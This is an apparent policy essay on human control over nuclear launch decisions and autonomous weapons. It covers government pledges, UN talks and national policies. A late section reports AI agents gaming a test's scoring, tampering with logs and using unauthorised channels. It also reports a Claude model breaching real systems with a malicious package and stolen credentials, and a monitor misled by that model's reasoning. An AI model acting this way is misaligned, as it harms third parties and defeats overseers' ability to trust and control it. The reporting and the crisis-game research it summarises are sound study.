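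Advanced AI could reverse this. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former US arms control officials, considers whether AI will make the oceans transparent, so that submarines can no longer hide. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, also warns that constant AI tracking could make states doubt that their nuclear forces would survive. But an attacker would have to find nearly every submarine. If ten are at sea and the attacker has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all ten is only 35%. If the chance for each is 99%, the chance of finding all ten rises to 90%. A small improvement in detection could therefore make a secure force vulnerable, and a government that had kept tight control for decades might start delegating launch authority again, to officers or to machines.

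### Perimeter

The Soviet Union responded to the same fear by building Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. Most public knowledge of it comes from former Soviet officers, especially Valery Yarynich, who worked on it.

In Yarynich's account, the high command would switch the system on during a crisis. Sensors monitored Soviet territory for the light, shock waves and radiation of nuclear explosions, while the system checked whether its links to the leadership still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch passed to a small crew of officers in a deep bunker. The crew could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the nuclear missiles below. Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version, but the leadership rejected it.

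People therefore had to act twice, once to switch the system on and once to fire. But it is doubtful that the crew could have exercised much judgment. Cut off in a bunker, they would have had standing orders for that situation and known little beyond what the system's instruments showed. Some other accounts describe Perimeter as fully automatic. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in service, but Russia has not published how it works now.

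By automating part of the Soviet military's response, Perimeter may also have made a hasty launch less likely. A leader with ten minutes to judge an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if he died. The ChinaTalk discussion covers why Russia needs an automated chain of command while the United States doesn't. One likely reason is that the United States keeps a larger share of its deployed warheads on submarines.

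### What governments have promised about AI

In October 2022 the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" means the promise also covers the analysis that reaches the president, where general AI would probably be most useful.

The Trump administration reaffirmed the policy in May 2026 with slightly different wording. It promised a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the decision, but dropped the phrase about all critical actions. The change may be only editorial, but an official who wanted more automation could argue that the new wording requires only one person somewhere in the process, such as an officer who passes on an AI's assessment. A fuller statement seems unlikely soon. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy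 chief, told senators in March that he planned no new formal review of nuclear policy because the 2018 review was good enough, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*.

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the statements of seven nuclear-armed states, not including Israel and North Korea.

| State | Statement | What people are to control |
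|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022, reaffirmed May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decision |
| Britain | 2022 | All critical actions that inform or execute the decision; political control at all times |
| France | 2022, noted again in 2026 | All critical actions that inform or execute the decision |
| China | November 2024 and November 2025 | The decision to use nuclear weapons; all relevant weapon systems |
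| Russia | Spring 2026 | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgment |
| India | February 2026 | Decisions on nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution | Supports human control of decisions on use |

China made its commitment in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met and jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not cover the information behind the decision, so a president would satisfy it by personally choosing among options that an AI had written, based on a warning that an AI had assessed.

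Russia's statement is the newest of the five from the main nuclear powers. In a report for the spring 2026 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia described human involvement as an "absolute constant" despite technological progress. Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter analysis, found no earlier Russian commitment of this kind. Russia's description fits Yarynich's account of Perimeter but doesn't confirm it, since a government could use the same words about a crew that had almost nothing to decide.

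The nuclear powers have been less willing to accept a rule written by others. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged them to publish policies stating that their AI-equipped command systems will stay under human control and will not initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons. Russia and the other nuclear powers opposed the resolution, according to Strategic Simplicity. The 2023 draft of a voluntary, American-led declaration on military AI contained a nuclear commitment, but Kimball points out that the published version omits it. A state that follows only its own statement can decide what "human control" means.

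#### The Shenzhen understanding

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, saying neither side would launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

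A nuclear launch is a major military operation by any definition, so even the narrower version preserves the 2024 commitment under a different American president. A single drone strike probably wouldn't count as a major military operation. Practical arrangements are still limited, but Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), which might help one government find out whether an alarming incident was deliberate.

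### What a ban on AI launch decisions would leave open

Congress has written a mild version of the principle into law. Section 1638 of the 2025 defence act makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise" the requirement for positive human actions in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The section does not cover the advice a president receives before making those decisions.

The Senate committee's draft for 2027, which was still undecided in early December, would go further and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Such a ban has had support from both parties since 2023, when Democrats and a Republican proposed it in Congress. Among this year's separate Democratic bills, Senator Elissa Slotkin's would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to authorise a launch, and Senator Adam Schiff's would forbid removing humans from decisions on nuclear use,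 according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban AI from nuclear targeting, Liang reports.

A ban that keeps machines out of the launch decision doesn't settle which person makes it or how much that person knows. It would not have stopped Eisenhower from delegating launch authority to his commanders, because they were human. It also would not clearly rule out a system like Perimeter with a crew in the bunker.

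Few governments seem eager to let AI give the launch order. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that none is likely to do so, now or in the future, but that arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed could make people more likely to start a nuclear war. Kimball similarly worries that a president with little time to decide could, because of automation bias, put too much trust in a menu of responses devised by algorithms.

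AI could give a president more time to decide on a nuclear launch, or no more than before, and both outcomes are compatible with a promise to keep a human in the loop. Suppose a warning leaves 20 minutes and the staff need 12 to assess it and prepare options, so the president has eight. If AI cuts the staff's work to two minutes, the president has 18. But if planners then set the deadline for a decision ten minutes earlier, so that missiles can launch sooner, the president again has eight minutes and has less human analysis to rely on.

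The US military already uses AI in work surrounding nuclear launch decisions. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, mainly for analysing data. But Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, say in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that putting AI into nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to using it in planning, intelligence and office work. They mention cybersecurity for nuclear command systems as one area of progress.

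Kimball proposes firmer barriers, including a physical separation between AI used for early warning and nuclear launch systems. He would also ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. A physical separation has an advantage over a written policy because nobody can remove it by reinterpreting the wording. However, it would not help a president who received a false warning if the AI had persuaded the people on both sides of the separation that the warning was real.

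### What the lasting rules have in common

Armed forces could do without what these rules banned, and a side that broke the rules put itself in danger. The rules were also simple enough for an official to tell whether an order broke them. The table applies these three conditions to each case, and then to human judgment over conventional autonomous weapons.

| Rule | Could forces do without what it forbids? | Would breaking it endanger the side that broke it? | Is the line simple? |
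|---|---|---|---|
| No germ weapons (United States) | Yes, with nuclear weapons | Yes, if others copied them or disease spread | Yes |
| No gas in battle | Mostly | Yes, if the enemy had gas | Yes |
| No blinding lasers | Yes | Somewhat, if others copied them | Mostly; it depends on what the laser was designed to do |
| People decide on nuclear launch | Yes, while enough weapons would survive an attack | Yes, through an accidental nuclear war | Yes for the order, no for the advice |
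| Human judgment over conventional autonomous weapons | Often not, under jamming or against large salvos | Sometimes, through friendly fire or escalation | No |

The danger to the side that breaks the rule is the only one of these reasons that applies to conventional autonomous weapons, and it applies only in part. An armed force whose drone hits the wrong truck usually suffers less than it would from an accidental nuclear launch. The other reasons don't apply, because the standard of "appropriate" judgment was deliberately written without a simple line and the weapons are valuable.

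The Pentagon's budget request shows how valuable it expects autonomous weapons to be. Senator Joni Ernst said in May 2026 that the request for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had risen from $225 million to $55 billion in a year, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told her that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating" and that he expected such policies to change more often than before. He gave the example of a space-based interceptor that would have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch. As with Eisenhower's air defences, officials are first seeking more automation against the fastest attacks.

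These few cases can't prove that the three conditions are enough. In several of them, outsiders could not see breaches, although visibility might seem just as important as the three conditions. They could see a gas attack, but not a germ laboratory or a secret delegation of launch authority. If breaches are hidden, a public rule may last for decades in name only while somebody ignores it.

Some narrower rules on autonomous weapons would meet the conditions much better. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that autonomous weapons might attack sites connected to an enemy's nuclear forces and provoke a nuclear response. Kimball also says that India attacked such infrastructure during its 2025 war with Pakistan. A directive could require a named senior officer to approve any strike on a missile base, an early-warning radar or a nuclear command post. Commanders could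 list the fixed sites in peacetime, so the line would be fairly simple, and a mistake could bring disaster on the attacker's own country. Mobile missile launchers would be harder to cover, because a commander who wanted to destroy them before they fired would have the strongest reason to ask for an exception.

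## What other military powers have promised, and whether it binds them

Britain has a published policy on human involvement in weapons that choose targets, and its ministers can replace it about as easily as the Pentagon can replace Directive 3000.09. France and Israel have set out their positions mainly in speeches and in statements to the United Nations. China and Russia say they favour human control, but neither has published an order that tells its officers when a person must approve an attack, so outsiders would have trouble noticing if either country changed its rules.

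### Britain

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) allows British forces to put AI into weapons, but requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. According to The Cove, ministry rules from November 2024 use a slightly different phrase, "appropriate human oversight".

Neither phrase requires a person to choose each target. In 2023 a member of Parliament asked James Cartlidge, a defence minister, to agree that weapons should always be under direct human control. Forces News reported that Cartlidge instead repeated the policy and added that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

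That second promise is weaker than it sounds. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the British government defined fully autonomous weapons as those that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. If officials decided that the appropriate involvement for a drone hunting tanks in an empty valley ended at launch, the drone could select its own targets without counting as fully autonomous, and Britain could field it without breaking its promise.

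In late May 2026 Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said at a drone industry event in Latvia that there must be a human in the loop, but Britain must "have the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". He said Britain's adversaries wouldn't care about having a human in the loop. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that ministers were re-examining whether humans should always choose the targets, and that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional.

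Carns insisted that his views were consistent with current policy. He has a case, since the policy lets the amount of human involvement vary, and he pointed out that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. But the 2022 policy requires at least some human involvement, so to make it optional, ministers would have to rewrite that requirement or add an exception for emergencies. They could do either without a vote in Parliament.

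Less than three weeks before Carns spoke, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility accidentally hit one in Latvia. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. According to the Financial Times, the Latvian military also discussed the theory that jamming had confused the drones and they had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. If so, the accident shows how a weapon that needs no link to an operator can endanger an ally.

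The UK government already has an opportunity to rewrite its rules, as in February it began reviewing how it regulates uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), published in June, promises new policy frameworks on the responsible use of AI. It also provides over £5 billion for autonomous systems over four years and gives a new AI taskforce work that includes swarms. Ministers have exempted the taskforce from standard financial and procedural controls, and the ministry has replaced its AI ethics panel with an "expert advisory group", according to the campaign group Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*. These changes don't remove the requirement for human involvement, but they may leave fewer people in a position to defend it.

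#### Burnham's line in the sand

On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will lead in 2027, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. His main worry, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, is AI that improves itself without human direction. The announcement doesn't mention weapons.

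Burnham's principle could therefore coexist with a looser weapons policy. A government could insist that AI companies be able to shut down their models while its army used drones that choose their own targets. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, which Britain signed, excludes national defence, and the Manchester Compact could do the same. Still, a prime minister who has said "always" in public would find it awkward to approve a policy that made human involvement optional, because opposition politicians would quote him.

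The compact would also need American support to have much effect on military AI. In September, President Trump wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that other NATO members are also debating whether to relax their limits. NATO's shared principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, wording that The Cove compares with the British and American versions. These principles would do little to stop a member from loosening its own rule.

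### France and Israel

In 2019 French defence minister Florence Parly said France would not entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine that acted fully autonomously and was beyond all human control. Two years later, the ministry's ethics committee advised France to renounce weapons that could change their own rules for engaging targets. The committee accepted "partially autonomous" weapons that carry out tasks within limits set by commanders. That seems to allow a drone that finds its own targets within an area and period chosen by an officer.

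France has also joined calls for common rules. On 22 October 2026 it was among 50 countries that said human control over the use of force was urgent, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. A French government that wanted more autonomy would probably start by moving weapons into the "partially autonomous" category. It would have little reason to drop the ban on machines that rewrite their own orders, because few commanders would want one.

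Israel has no public equivalent of Directive 3000.09. Its diplomats have told the UN that people will always apply judgment during the life cycle of autonomous weapons, which includes design and testing as well as use. An engineer who chose the list of objects a drone may attack would satisfy that promise. The Israeli military has described the AI targeting systems it uses in Gaza as "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", according to The Cove. That statement describes the software's purpose but doesn't set a minimum time that an officer must spend on each target.

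### Russia

Russian diplomats argue that the existing law of war is enough. They accept that people should control weapons, but want each state to decide what form that control takes. Under such a rule, nobody else could judge whether a state had complied.

Russia has also been particular about where the talks take place. In 2023 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons. Russia voted against it, and its representative argued that it would undermine the expert group already discussing the subject in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single state can block them, whereas Russia has only one vote in the General Assembly. Kostenko summarises a Guardian report that Russia also dragged out the Geneva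 talks in November 2026.

Russia already uses the V2U drone in combat, and its operators can't recall it after launch. The Financial Times reports that Russian forces are also thought to use Lancet drones to attack autonomously, although how far people are involved is unclear.

None of this shows that Russia has changed a rule, because no published Russian rule forbids such attacks. Commanders in Moscow may have approved the V2U's autonomous use for all their forces, or a few drone units may have tried it on their own. If the commanders approved it, Russian forces would probably fight the same way in another war, but if individual units improvised, a later order could stop them or extend the practice to all Russian forces.

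### China

In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, China proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and gave five characteristics that define them:

- the weapon carries enough force to kill;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and extends its own abilities beyond what people expected.

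If a weapon must have all five characteristics to meet the definition in China's proposal, hardly any weapon does. The Israeli Harpy drone selects its own targets, but it falls outside the definition because it attacks only radars and doesn't learn. So does any drone with a working "stop" command. The fourth characteristic adds little, because the law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons. Under the proposal, China would accept highly autonomous weapons that people can suspend at any time.

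Advanced general AI would fit the fifth characteristic in China's proposal better than any present drone, since a planning agent could revise its methods during a campaign in ways its makers had not foreseen. But a commander could still switch the agent off, and under a strict reading of the proposal that alone would make it acceptable. China could therefore hand over most of its targeting to such an agent without changing its proposal.

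China's later statements have been broader but no more precise. In November 2025 it promised human control over all relevant weapon systems, but did not explain what control involves. It says it favours a binding treaty "when conditions have matured", according to Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, quoted in Excélsior. In The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'*, she calls the Chinese position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". The ambiguity lets Beijing present itself as friendlier to a treaty than Washington is, and decide later whether conditions have matured.

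Chinese military writers are more direct. In 2017 Elsa Kania, an American researcher on the Chinese armed forces, described how some of them expected a battlefield "singularity", when people could no longer keep up and would have to leave most decisions to machines. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles in 2024 and found more cautious experts, who worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and AI that commanders could not trust. These writers are individuals debating each other, so neither group's views show what orders a Chinese drone unit has.

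China's purchases suggest a move towards more autonomy. Researchers at Georgetown examined 343 Chinese military AI contracts from 2020 and found many for intelligent and autonomous vehicles. In April 2018, China told the Geneva talks that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. That same month, its air force publicised a contest for autonomous drone swarms. This was consistent with China's position, because it had not proposed to ban the development of such weapons. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, its armed forces showed uncrewed aircraft, submarines and four-legged robots, but observers could not tell from the parade whether these machines need permission to fire.

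### Thirteen years of talks at the United Nations

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Governments have added protocols to it on particular weapons, including one that bans blinding lasers. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the talks for 13 years.

Progress has been slow. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the United States, Japan and others blocked any step towards binding rules at the treaty's review conference in December 2021. In 2023 the members told a group of government experts to agree by consensus on the "elements" of an instrument, but left its form open, so it could be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. The experts could therefore draft rules for years without settling whether anyone would have to obey them.

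The Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a single draft. In September 2025, 42 states said it was a good enough basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons on 5 September 2026. Campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

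#### How the votes moved

Supporters of a treaty have brought a resolution to the General Assembly every autumn. The table gives the First Committee's votes. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, published the 2024 and 2025 figures in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and a later report (2025).

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
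| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

The vote totals have barely changed, and small shifts mean little because they depend on which countries are present. In 2023 the full Assembly passed the resolution with 152 votes in favour, 12 fewer than in the committee. The next year it passed with 166, five more than in the committee. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reports new votes from countries such as Botswana and Grenada. In December 2025 the full Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

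The United States voted for the resolution under President Biden and against it under President Trump. Israel abstained in 2023 and voted against it in 2026, when Russia, Belarus and North Korea also opposed it. China abstained in both years.

The American change may partly reflect stronger wording, since the 2023 resolution mainly asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views, whereas the 2026 one called for negotiations. But wording can't explain all of it, because in December 2025 the United States also voted against a resolution on military AI that did little more than arrange informal discussions in Geneva. That resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. American diplomats now seem to object to the UN process itself as well as to binding limits.

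These votes are not binding, because a General Assembly resolution of this kind is a recommendation. The United States switched sides in the voting without changing Directive 3000.09. The switch is better evidence of what the administration wants from the revised directive than of what American forces are allowed to do today.

#### The November 2026 review conference

Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, asked the review conference that opened on 16 November to start negotiations. The United States had proposed five years of work on a non-binding instrument, while campaigners wanted a treaty within a year. On 21 November, the members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument.

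The UN mandate lets the experts recommend whether the result should be binding, so that question is still open. Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

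Both descriptions are fair. The experts now have to produce an instrument, not just its "elements", in less than half the time Washington wanted. But the members will again decide by consensus in 2028. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six sceptical governments each have a 70% chance of accepting a binding text. If they decided independently, the chance of all six accepting would be about 12%. In practice they watch each other, so if one large power changed its mind, the rest might follow.

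Even a binding protocol would apply only to states that chose to join it, so the United States or Russia could let the others adopt one and stay out. A member could also leave with a year's notice, though it would stay bound if it was at war when the year ended. The landmine treaty has a similar rule, and Russia's neighbours left that treaty while still at peace.

### Rules that nobody outside can read

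A government can change a secret rule without outsiders seeing either version. Suppose a classified Chinese order from 2024 requires an operator to confirm every target a drone swarm identifies, and a new order in 2028 drops that requirement for operations at sea. Chinese diplomats could give the same speech in Geneva in both years, and both orders would fit the 2022 definition. No independent legislature would be told of the change, whereas the American defence committees must be told when the US rule changes.

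Outsiders would miss a stricter order just as easily. A rival willing to keep requiring human approval if China did would not be reassured by an order it had never heard of. China might therefore accept the military disadvantages of restraint without getting any restraint from its rivals in return.

The United States has also become somewhat less open about its rules. Its April targeting doctrine is unreleased, its revised autonomy directive is overdue, and part of the new policy will be in a classified annex. A change to the American rules should still be easier to detect than a change to China's, because the government must notify Congress and journalists can interview officials who disagree with the decision.

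When a force has published no rules, analysts have to look at what it builds and does. Captured drones are the most direct evidence. Suppose investigators examine 20 wrecks of one type and find no radio receiver in any of them. If one in seven drones of that type had a receiver, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding none in 20, so investigators could be fairly confident that most fly without one. This holds only if the wrecks are a fair sample, and they may not be, because drones that explode as intended leave less to examine. A missing receiver also doesn't establish who chose the target, as the Libyan case showed. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in an attack.

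The pace of attacks can show how little time operators had to review each target. If ten operators attack 600 separate targets in ten minutes, each operator has at most ten seconds per target on average, even without a pause. That rules out careful review during the attack, though someone may still have looked at the targets. Analysts would also need to know that the operators hadn't approved a list of fixed targets the day before.

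Staffing may be the best long-term sign of whether a force intends to have people approve individual targets, because it is hard to fake. Such a force needs operators, consoles and communications roughly in proportion to its drones. If it buys ten times as many drones while its operator schools stay the same size, it has probably decided to let each person approve more targets at once, or to drop human approval altogether. Budgets, job advertisements and satellite pictures of training bases could reveal this years before a war. Observers could also watch exercises to see whether units keep attacking after their communications are jammed.

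None of these signs would reveal a change made in software, and a country may adopt such a change by using an ally's system. Australia has not settled on a standard for human judgment in its published doctrine, according to The Cove, so in practice its commanders follow the standard a coalition partner has built into the targeting system. If the Pentagon revised its directive and then loosened the settings of a shared system, Australian officers could end up working under a new rule that no Australian minister had approved.

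## Which reasons for human judgment survive when AI becomes more capable

A military could more easily defend removing the human check from a targeting system if the software were better than the officers who check it. Some reasons for keeping those officers depend on the machine's mistakes, so they weaken as it improves. Other reasons concern who controls the machine, who answers for a death and who commands the force. Better AI may leave these reasons intact or strengthen them.

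### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

Anthropic refused to let its models power fully autonomous weapons partly because it considered them too unreliable. Amodei (2026) said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company had offered to help the Pentagon make such systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted. Having offered to help fix this problem, Anthropic will find it harder to object to such weapons once someone has fixed it.

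Amodei also wrote that such weapons need proper oversight and guardrails, which did not yet exist. Better software wouldn't supply these by itself. Someone would still have to decide who can recall the weapon, who reads its records and who can ground the fleet after an accident.

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has identified who is in front of it. It feels no fear or anger, and it could report crimes by the soldiers beside it. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half of soldiers and marines agreed that troops should treat civilians with dignity and respect. He didn't think the machines of the time were good enough, and he supported a moratorium until they were.

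Arkin compares the machine with real soldiers, who are often tired and frightened, rather than with a perfect soldier. By that standard, reliability is a reason to require human approval only while people catch more mistakes than they cause. Once the machine is clearly better, reliability becomes a reason to remove people from the decision if they reject good advice as often as the West Point cadets did.

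However, systems with the same average accuracy can differ in how many errors they make at once. If 1,000 drones each have a 0.1% chance per day of attacking the wrong target, and their errors are independent, the force can expect about one mistake a day and will hardly ever see more than five. But if all the drones run the same software and share a flaw, there could instead be a 0.1% chance each day that all 1,000 go wrong together. The average is still one mistake a day, but the chance of all the drones failing together at least once in a year is about 31%. Human operators also share training and prejudices, but they are less alike than copies of one program. A force therefore has a reason to keep somebody who can stop the whole fleet, even after it no longer requires human approval for each shot.

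### Doing the task in a way nobody wanted

An AI system can identify everything correctly and still do something its commander would have forbidden. Two sets of incidents in 2026 made this concern much less hypothetical.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then worked together for days to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) used an unauthorised channel.

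In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error left the models online. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing its surroundings as simulated. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, it still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

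Anthropic blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. It found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. But its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. In a later simulation of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do serious harm about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. More capable models can therefore also be better behaved, although Anthropic is cautious about how far a simulation predicts real-world conduct.

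The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That offers little reassurance to an armed force, which would be ordering its AI to attack. An agent ordered to disable a radar might cut power to the whole district, including the hospital, because nobody had listed the hospital as off limits. It might also treat a real border as part of an exercise.

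A military could use a second AI to monitor the first. Anthropic tried this on its own incidents, and one kind of monitor missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch an AI system are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated.

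These are good reasons to keep people who can limit, inspect and stop an AI system, but weaker reasons to have an officer approve each target, because an officer who sees only the final proposal can't tell how the agent arrived at it. They also matter less for a small drone that compares camera images with a list of vehicles, which makes no plans of its own and whose main risks are recognition errors and hacking. An agent that plans operations, writes code and gives orders to other agents can do unintended things in many more ways. The need for control is therefore greatest in headquarters, where Directive 3000.09 covers the software least.

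### Language models in crisis games

Researchers have studied larger decisions by letting language models play the leaders of countries in invented crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put the same model in charge of eight countries for 14 turns. On each turn, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three starting situations.

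All five models escalated at the start, and their countries tended to build up their armed forces although they could have disarmed. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear attack, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat did so in at most 0.21% of their actions. The rate was about 7% for GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. Companies have long since replaced these models, but the contrast suggests that training affects how readily a model escalates.

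A newer experiment produced far more nuclear use. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the other two six times and itself once. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention, then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

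In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and in 76% at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because a rule simulating accidents made its chosen action more extreme. No model picked any of the eight options for conceding, even when it was losing.

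Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to escalate. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. But each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne can't completely separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario. If the effect is real, a model that showed restraint in a test without time pressure could behave very differently in a war.

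#### Models or rules?

Researchers disagree about why the models escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the models' training texts. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve, but much less about how to accept defeat. To deter their enemies, governments also publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and they express their doubts in private meetings that the training texts don't cover.

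League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the escalation comes from the design of the games. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, they put two AI-led nuclear powers into a border crisis and let each set its own aims. The two sides avoided war, and avoided it again when the researchers gave one of them extra tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear only when that side had an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write any move they liked, while Payne's chose from a menu, so it is unclear which difference from Payne's games mattered.

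The rules of Payne's game give this explanation some support. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. A player may therefore have escalated only because it understood how to win.

Even then, the results would be a concern, because commanders give their staff objectives. If a goal such as "take the island by Friday" is enough to make a cautious model reckless, an armed force would create the conditions for recklessness every time it used the system as intended.

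#### Small changes, different answers

Other experiments have tested how steady a model's choices are. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 9,514 multiple-choice questions, five times each. On questions about escalation, each model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in between 8% and 23% of its answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and actual use made up less than 2% of any model's answers.

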